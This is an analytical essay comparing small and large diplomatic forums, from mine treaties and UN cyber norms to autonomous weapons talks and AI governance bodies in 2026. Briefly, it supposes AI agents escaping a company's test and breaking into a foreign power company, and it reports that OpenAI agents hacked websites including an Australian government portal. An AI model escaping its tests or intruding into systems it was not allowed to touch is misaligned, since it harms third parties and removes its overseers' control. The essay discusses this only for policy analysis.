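The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons. From early 1994 the parties worked on a stronger protocol on mines, first in a group of experts and then at a review conference. Fewer than sixty states belonged to the convention at the time, but they included the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The parties decided by consensus and adopted the protocol on 3 May 1996.

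Many governments and campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person's presence or contact. In October 1996, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. Fifty came as full participants, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria supplied the first draft. Any state that endorsed the aim of a ban could participate fully in the final negotiations in Oslo, and two-thirds of the participants could adopt the text if consensus failed. In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

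| Anti-personnel mines | CCW protocol of 1996 | Ottawa treaty of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| Mines outside marked and guarded areas | 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days; no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days | Banned |
| Detection | Each mine must contain the equivalent of at least 8 grams of iron | Not needed |
| Stockpiles | No limit on permitted types | Destroy within four years |
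| Existing minefields | Clear them, or keep them marked and fenced, once fighting ends | Clear within ten years, with possible extensions |
| Delays and exceptions | Up to nine years' delay for the main technical rules | No reservations |

The protocol is very precise but requires much less of its parties than the Ottawa treaty. A government could comply by replacing its old mines with newer ones that self-destruct, which suited countries rich enough to make them.

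The Oslo participants adopted the ban without a vote, but the possibility of a vote probably affected the bargaining. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, and permission to keep anti-personnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got them. In Oslo it lacked enough support and withdrew its proposals the day before the text was final. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas did not join the treaty.

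It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two texts comes from the voting rule, because the Ottawa process also had a different membership and an entry condition that discouraged most opponents of a ban from taking part. A group that already agreed on the aim might have written the same treaty by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament provides a little more evidence about what a consensus forum with all the large military powers would have done. The United States proposed negotiating a ban there in January 1997, but the members never agreed to begin.

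The Ottawa treaty's parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and no party withdrew for a quarter of a century. Then the five European Union members that border Russia left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia had kept and was using in Ukraine. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a party at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

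The withdrawals fit Verdier's finding that a state with a neighboring rival is slower to renounce a weapon. Finland and Poland had joined in 2012, when they thought war with Russia unlikely. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its absence from the treaty mattered much more to them.

All five countries that left the Ottawa treaty still belong to the CCW protocol, as do Russia and Ukraine. The weaker protocol therefore covers both sides of the border with Russia, which the Ottawa treaty never did. But Russia has still laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, so the protocol has given Ukrainian civilians little visible protection.

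### Cyber operations

Between 2004 and 2021 the UN Secretary-General appointed six groups of government experts to discuss the security of computer networks. Each group had 15 to 25 members, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and met in private and decided by consensus. In 2015 one group, with 20 members, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure.

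The next group, with 25 members, failed to agree in June 2017, even though it was small, met behind closed doors, and had the previous group's text to build on. Cuba publicly objected to passages on self-defence and the laws of war, which it thought would help justify military responses to cyber attacks. Russia and China reportedly had similar objections.

In 2018 the General Assembly approved two successors. Russia's proposal for a working group open to every UN member passed by 119 votes to 46, and a United States proposal for another group of 25 experts passed by 138 to 12. The two groups worked on the same subject at the same time, and both decided by consensus.

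| | Open working group | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All 193 UN members | 25 states |
| Formal sessions | Three, mostly public | Four, in private |
| Report agreed | 12 March 2021 | 28 May 2021 |
| Norms | Reaffirms the eleven norms of 2015 | Also explains how states might apply each one |
| Laws of war | No explicit mention | Notes that they apply, but only in armed conflict |
| Legal force | None | None |

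Of the four comparisons, this one comes closest to testing the effect of membership alone. The small group wrote the more precise text, as advocates of restricted forums would expect, but the difference was modest. The open working group's success is perhaps more surprising. If 193 states each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be about one in 20,000. Yet the open group reached consensus at its first attempt, and a second open group also agreed on a final report in 2025.

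The working group probably succeeded because its report committed states to little. The norms were voluntary, and most states had already endorsed them in the Assembly. The working group also took its main content from the 2015 expert group, so the case is a mild form of multilateralisation.

The two groups were not independent tests, however. The major powers belonged to both and often sent the same diplomats, and the expert group finished eleven weeks after the working group had shown what Russia, China and the United States would accept. The American government had also changed that January. The expert group might have failed again if it had met alone.

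No state rejected the results, but the results committed states to little. In December 2021 the Assembly endorsed both reports without a vote, in a resolution that Russia and the United States had sponsored together. It did not appoint another expert group. The second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 and agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all UN members, decides by consensus and holds a review every five years. Russia had wanted a binding treaty, while most Western governments wanted to concentrate on carrying out the existing norms. They can continue that debate in the Global Mechanism. Small states gained a permanent seat, but governments still conduct cyber operations against one another, and the norms provide no penalty for doing so.

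### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. In November 2026, a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen and a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva each produced agreements on the military use of AI, within three days of each other.

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

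Bessent's account is almost all the public evidence for this agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a Chinese state news agency report of a more general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, and they have yet to decide which operations count as "major".

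An earlier pledge by the United States and China was better documented. In 2024 both governments recorded that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. The pledge covered only that decision, and the two governments' accounts of it matched.

The CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for much longer. Its parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings, and they set up a group of experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention now has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and still decides by consensus.

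From 2024 to 2026 the expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings on possible elements of an agreement. Its chair reported that the group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements describe what counts as an autonomous weapon and affirm that the laws of war apply. They also call for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and clear responsibility for what the weapons do.

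As usual, consensus required concessions. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and thought each state should decide for itself how humans would control the weapons. Because the mandate barred the experts from prejudging the legal nature of the instrument, both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the text.

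The review conference therefore had to decide what to do with these elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed binding negotiations.

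The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda, and at the end of the week it refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to the campaigner Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early on 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, also said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", but he does not name them in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

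A News reported that under the new mandate, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form. They must now develop an instrument, while the previous mandate covered only its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", according to A News, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The agreement does not commit anyone to a treaty, and any party can object again in 2028.

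The conference shut several states that are not parties to the convention out of the final negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president in protest, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Campaigners complained that they had also missed many of the discussions. The Non-Aligned Movement had earlier passed up some influence within the convention by not putting forward a candidate for president. The Western group therefore nominated Thöni, a United Nations transcript shows.

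### A majority that could not decide

In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and in which every UN member has a vote, had backed negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

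Support had stayed almost level while the resolutions demanded more. In 2023, according to a United Nations summary, the committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The Assembly adopted later resolutions by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). India voted against in 2023 but was not among the opponents in 2026. The United States was not among the opponents or abstainers in 2023 but voted no in 2026.

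These votes help separate the effect of the CCW's decision rule from that of its membership. Fewer than 70 UN members are outside the CCW, so more than 90 of the 163 supporters must belong to it. Stop Killer Robots similarly counted more than 95 states that backed a treaty at the conference itself. Two-thirds of the 128 parties is 86, so the CCW would probably have opened negotiations with the same members if it could have decided by a two-thirds majority.

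This estimate has some weaknesses. A vote for a resolution in New York commits a government to less than a vote for a negotiating mandate in Geneva. Accounts of national positions also conflict. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

The comparison with Shenzhen is much less exact, because the two agreements have different subjects. Bessent described a rule about who launches a major operation, while the CCW deals with how a weapon chooses its targets. If a general orders a swarm of drones into a city, a human has launched the operation, even if the drones then select their own targets. The United States and China could keep the promise Bessent described and still deploy the weapons that most governments want to restrict.

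The American delegation in Geneva mentioned the leaders' talks on human control while hesitating to accept a binding treaty, according to Antena 3. This report does not show that the United States used the small forum as a reason to do less in the large one, though governments may sometimes do so. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

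### Precision, bindingness and coverage

| Outcome | Precision | Bindingness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | A single clear ban, with detailed verification | A treaty, but not in force | 178 ratifications, with nine required states missing |
| CCW mines protocol, 1996 | Numerical limits on how mines must work | Binding | Over 100 states, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States |
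| Ottawa treaty, 1997 | A complete ban with deadlines | Binding, with six months' notice to withdraw | About 160 states, but none of those five |
| Cyber expert report, 2021 | Eleven norms with guidance on each | Voluntary | 25 authors, later endorsed by the Assembly |
| Open cyber report, 2021 | The same norms with less detail | Voluntary | All UN members |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | One reported sentence with its main term undefined | An unwritten political understanding | Two states |
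| CCW mandate, 2026 | A subject and a deadline, but no agreed rules | Legal form undecided | 128 parties |
| First Committee resolution, 2026 | A call for negotiations | A recommendation | 163 states in favour |

The smallest forum, a conversation between two presidents, produced the vaguest outcome. This counts against the idea that a few states tend to write more exact rules than many, though such a conversation is a poor test of what the presidents' negotiators could draft. The two groups that discussed cyber security are a fairer comparison, and the smaller group was somewhat more precise.

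None of these outcomes combines demanding terms, legal force and participation by all the main military powers. The Ottawa treaty is demanding and legally binding, but some of those powers have not joined. The CCW protocol binds the major powers but allows them to keep their mines, and the test ban would bind them if they all ratified it. Supporters of restricted forums can read this as a trade-off between demanding terms and wide participation. We would also expect these outcomes if some powerful governments did not want the limits, in which case a smaller forum that included them would have done no better.

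Negotiations on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states, about 84 per cent of the UN's members, but the five opponents include two of the leading developers. The understanding between the United States and China covers two of the most important states, but not Russia or Israel.

### Votes, vetoes and the order of forums

In none of the four subjects did a small group of rivals decide by vote. A state would probably not attend such a forum if it expected its rivals to outvote it on its own weapons. Rivals therefore meet in small groups only if each has a veto, while votes usually take place in forums with a wide or self-selected membership. If we ignore this pattern when comparing small and large forums, we may mistake effects of the veto for effects of membership.

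A vote also leaves the losing side free to stay out of the treaty, as India did with the test ban and the United States did with the Ottawa treaty. Under a consensus rule, the same governments would have weakened or blocked the texts, but any text they accepted might have bound them.

In each case the later forum was faster partly because other negotiators had already done some of its work, which makes the forums' speeds hard to compare. The Assembly took three weeks to adopt a test ban that the Conference had spent two and a half years writing. The governments that met in Ottawa already knew from the CCW talks who would support a complete ban, and the open cyber group began with norms that twenty states had drafted.

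If the experts on autonomous weapons fail to agree by 2028, supporters of a treaty could likewise turn to the General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots has named it as a possible forum if the CCW cannot reach consensus, according to A News. The Assembly could start from the elements that the experts adopted in September 2026, which Russia and the United States did not block. Its members could restore what Austria regretted losing, but each addition would give those two governments another reason to stay out.

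## AI forums from 2023 to 2026

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons within an existing treaty, but they have set up new forums for most other questions about advanced AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred international bodies that deal with AI. The forums below range in membership from two governments to all 193 members of the United Nations, and none has produced a binding rule.

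| Forum | Who takes part | How they get in | How they decide | Main output | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue (2026) | Two governments | Mutual agreement | Both must agree | A channel for AI incidents, agreed in principle | Every other state |
| Pax Silica (2025) | The United States and partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India | American invitation | Each state signs a declaration | Cooperation on supplies of chips and minerals | China |
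| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Membership of the G7 | Consensus | A voluntary code for AI developers | China, India |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine states and the EU | Invitation | Each institute chooses which tests to join | Joint tests of AI models | China |
| AI summits (2023–26) | 28 states and the EU at the first | The host's invitation | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declarations | The United States and Britain did not sign in 2025 |
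| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | All UN members | Open to all | No vote | A summary by the chairs | Nobody, by rule |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 experts | Appointment by the General Assembly | The experts write their own report | Annual assessments | Governments, as members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China) | No settled membership by June 2026 | Open to any sovereign state | Not yet specified | A statement of purpose | Too early to tell |

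### A channel between two capitals

American and Chinese officials discussed AI on 20 September 2026 while preparing for a summit in Washington, and Trump and Xi reached an agreement later that week. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two steps, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government explained what would count as an incident.

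The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might retaliate. A call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if Washington already knew about the escape and Beijing believed the explanation. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the caller would need to send evidence, such as records of what the agents had done.

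This subject suits a two-country forum because the message must reach one government within hours and its details could help someone repeat the intrusion. But accidents can affect countries outside the agreement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Neither government's description of the channel mentions a duty to warn a third country.

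Before the November round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The reported understanding on human involvement in major military operations was just as vague, as TechRadar observed. Over eight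 weeks, the two governments had made several more promises but had not published any rules.

Trump has generally resisted AI regulation. In September he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A dialogue with China lets Washington address a shared danger without accepting rules from governments that have no leading AI companies. The argument for this approach is fairly strong, since few other governments could stop the release of a dangerous model. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

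The dialogue has also continued during a dispute over chips. New American export restrictions took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. The talks went ahead, perhaps because neither side had to give anything up. Talks on limiting AI would be harder to separate from the dispute, because chips determine how much AI each side can build.

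### Clubs for supply and testing

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its non-binding declaration, and the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. A small forum suits this subject because members can keep some of the benefits, such as investment and more reliable supplies, for themselves. Falkner found that climate clubs usually lacked benefits of this kind. But Pax Silica sets no limits on AI, so it provides little evidence of whether a club could agree on any.

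The G7 published a voluntary code for AI developers in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Guey and colleagues class it as "values-gated", meaning that states enter on the basis of shared political values, here human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The group's "trusted partner" plan of June 2026 also lets members decide which outsiders qualify. Requiring shared values probably makes a text easier to write, but it excludes China, whose compliance the members would most want.

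The network of AI safety institutes is more technical. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU founded the network in November 2024. Its members have since dropped "safety" from its name and put more emphasis on measurement.

In their first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. If an international rule relied on such a test without specifying the method, two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it complied. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

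Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, so any institute could download them without a company having to disclose anything confidential. The exercise showed that the institutes could work together on measurement, but not whether a company would let foreign institutes examine an unreleased model, or whether one government would share a worrying result with nine others.

### From Bletchley to Delhi, and the Paris Call

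The AI summits are harder to classify as restricted or inclusive. The host chooses the guests, as Washington did for the Nuclear Security Summits, but hosts have invited rivals, companies and a growing number of developing countries.

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans. Governments also issued a statement there, which China did not join. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later in Delhi, more than eighty governments and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. By then the summits dealt less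 with severe risks and more with access to AI and its economic benefits.

The membership of the early summits only partly fits the idea that adding guests made the summits shallower. In Guey and colleagues' coding, Seoul had slightly narrower membership than Bletchley (0.55 compared with 0.60 on a scale where 1 is universal) but gave more attention to development. Hosts also had different priorities, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The United States might not have signed at Paris even with half as many guests.

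In November 2026 French President Macron held a remote meeting with governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Tests would cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results.

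The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The directory could also omit some of the most important results because they are sensitive, such as a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If developers may decide what to withhold, the public could see mostly reassuring tests. An independent body could reduce this problem by seeing the full results and publishing only its judgement.

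### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The General Assembly created two open institutions for AI in August 2025, the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets every UN member discuss AI, and its chairs then publish a summary. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence each year. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Their mandate excludes military AI.

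The strongest argument for a UN forum is that AI affects countries that no restricted forum would invite. A government with few researchers can use the UN panel's assessments instead of relying on a company or a rival power. However, the panel cannot inspect laboratories, and a summary by the chairs creates no commitments. Secretary-General António Guterres has supported exploring a stronger institution that could set standards and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

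China proposed its own organisation in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared its proposed design with fourteen other AI bodies and texts. They scored each one on how strongly it emphasised various principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

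orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

A positive score means more emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative score means more emphasis on rights and safety. Breadth of membership is scored from 0 to 1. Organisation is scored separately, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth | Organisation (out of 5) |
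|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no existing organisation is open to every state, applies no test of political values, and focuses on development. The scores support this conclusion less firmly than Guey and colleagues suggest, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all, leans towards development, and scores only half a point below China's 2023 initiative. A different judgement on one principle would make the two scores equal. Guey and colleagues have not yet tested whether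 other coders would give the same scores.

WAICO also gets the top score for breadth, although its membership is not yet settled. The right to join is a poor predictor of who will take part, as Article 36's counts of speakers at the UN nuclear talks showed. The founders had not yet said who would pay for the organisation or how it would make decisions, so a state could not tell whether joining would give it any influence.

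The case for WAICO is stronger than its scores for organisation suggest. None of the eight Western-led bodies in the comparison makes closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, and six give it no emphasis. A government that mainly wants computing power and trained staff therefore has good reason to look elsewhere. China has its own interests in WAICO, since an organisation based on respect for sovereignty is unlikely to question how its members use AI at home. Guey and colleagues also expect WAICO to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, an older group of mostly democratic countries. If many states join both, that would suggest they are keeping their options open rather than choosing between rival camps.

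### Middle powers respond

Three days before the September summit between Trump and Xi, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal on advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

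The signatories were outside the US–China talks, but most were US allies. Eleven belong to NATO, and Australia also has a defence treaty with the United States. The other eight were Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Washington's allies evidently do not assume that bilateral talks will protect their interests. However, the appeal contains no complaint about exclusion, and its sponsors may have wanted stronger rules whatever the two powers were discussing.

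The declaration created no agency and left the thresholds for later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some of the absent governments might prefer to launch their own text. This is consistent with France organising the Paris Call seven weeks later and with Britain wanting to develop safety standards through the G20 during its 2027 presidency. If so, governments that agreed on much of the substance were competing to host the negotiations.

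Singapore, India and South Korea have each stayed in several of these forums. This is a sensible hedge for a country that buys American technology, trades heavily with China and cannot know which forum will matter.

| | Singapore | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a founder | Founding member |
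| Hosted an AI summit | No | Delhi, 2026 | Seoul, 2024 |
| Among the first to sign the September appeal | Yes | No | No |

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI risks cross borders and safeguards would need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. India also took part in a 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which has the same orientation score as WAICO. India has therefore joined an American-led club on supply and endorsed a text whose priorities are close to China's. South Korea's choices look more consistently pro-American, though its absence from the appeal might reflect its relations with Washington, doubts about the text or timing.

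### Licences for third countries

The American chip rule of 16 November showed that this hedging offers little protection. China had been getting around export controls by renting computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Rimjhim Singh's article *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China lost all of that access, it would have to expand its remaining capacity by a third to replace it.

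The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a centre that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the customer is. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, and says the rule will disrupt chip designers based in Israel unless they already have approval.

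Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, which gave them a part in discussions about supply but evidently no veto over American controls. In this respect Pax Silica is weaker than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where any member can block a change to the guidelines. The American government wrote the rule alone and put it into effect within three days. Others may comment within 60 days of publication, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

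China responded by threatening countermeasures. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own oversight. The week before the rule appeared, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. He may have hoped to persuade Washington that extra controls were unnecessary. Open defiance would be risky for any of these governments, because the rule allows the US Commerce Department to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting their exports to the United States.

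Washington reasonably argues that controls on China mean little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in nearby countries. But acting on that argument teaches other countries that American supply can change suddenly. This could make Chinese chips or an organisation such as WAICO more attractive to them, though Chinese suppliers would first need enough good chips to sell.

### When companies hold the secrets

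In most of the arms control cases, governments owned the weapons and could count them. The leaders who agreed in 1963 to stop atmospheric nuclear tests could order their own officials to comply. With advanced AI, a company is usually the first to know what a model can do and whether it has escaped from a test, so a government may have to negotiate about facts that only its companies know.

The US government cannot use the incident channel to warn China about an escaped AI agent until the company responsible has noticed the escape and reported it. If companies are allowed to wait several weeks before reporting, a telephone line between the two governments will save little time. A domestic reporting requirement would probably improve the channel more than another clause in the international agreement would.

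Secrecy is also different in AI because companies hide information from competitors as well as from foreign states. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections become dangerous when they reveal a military weakness. An AI inspection might instead reveal a training method worth billions of dollars, even if the inspectors come from an ally. Information may therefore not flow freely even in a forum of friendly states. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer exchanges on risk assessment but added that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Allowing these differences might make cooperation easier to accept, but inspectors would have fewer methods in common.

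Including companies in a forum, as the Paris Call did, brings in the people who have the information, but it also lets them help write the rules they will follow. Arms control negotiators faced a milder form of this problem when military officials supplied the figures for talks on force levels. A workable compromise is for companies to supply evidence and comment on methods while governments decide what to require.

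Chips are closer to the older arms control cases because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, and the American rule applies whether or not the companies agree with it. Export controls on nuclear equipment are therefore a better precedent for controls on chips than nuclear test bans are for limits on models.

### A lead of about four months

A club can ignore outsiders as long as they lack the capability it wants to limit. In AI, that may not be long. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a capability that appeared in a closed model on the day of the September summit would appear by late January in an open model, which anyone could download.

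Few of the negotiations described so far were that quick. Even the ten-day Moscow talks of 1963 followed years of earlier talks, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe took twenty months of formal negotiation. If governments started negotiating when a dangerous capability first appeared and took twenty months to sign a treaty, open models would have had the capability for the last sixteen of those months.

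This is a serious problem for the plan to let a few states agree first and recruit the rest later. It also affects the September appeal's idea of convening states when a threshold is crossed, because a meeting with no prepared response might use up much of the four months. Governments would do better to agree in advance what each would do at a given threshold, and to set that threshold somewhat below the level they fear.

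The lag is an average measure of general ability, however, and open models might trail by more or less time in the few skills that matter most for weapons. Having a model also does not guarantee the ability to use it on a large scale. A small cluster of chips can run a powerful open model for a few people, but training its successor takes many thousands of chips. Control over chips would still limit what most outsiders could do, even though it could not take back a published model.

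Open models do not show that every state needs to be in the first round of negotiations. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the leading closed and open developers, while an agreement among Western democracies alone could not. The short lag between closed and open models is therefore a stronger argument for including China than for including a country such as Portugal.

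The United States and China would face difficulty later, when they want everyone else to accept a limit on publishing models. Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that China has been courting other countries with open-source AI. For many governments and companies, open models are a cheap way to use advanced AI without depending on an American supplier. They would lose that access under a rule they had no part in writing. The nuclear powers faced a similar objection in the 1960s and promised help with peaceful technology in return. The AI equivalent might be subsidised computing or access to closed models. China might have to offer it too, since it would be giving up a useful source of influence.

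American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open models, according to Singh's report. A national ban could keep the models out of American businesses, but users elsewhere could still download them. The ban might also push those users further towards Chinese technology.

### Joining a small track to a wide one

Several proposals, including Velasco and colleagues' two-track plan for the summits, try to combine the benefits of restricted and inclusive forums. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also called for verification, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents that threaten global security, according to ChannelNews. Such rules would cover Anthropic, so his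 support shows that at least one developer can accept them, but it should not settle how strict they are.

In a two-track design, the small group would run tests, examine incidents and check that evidence is genuine, because this work needs secrecy or expertise. The wide group would decide which risks deserve attention and what countries should receive in return for restraint. The eight non-aligned states proposed a similar division of work between scientists and governments for a nuclear test ban in 1962.

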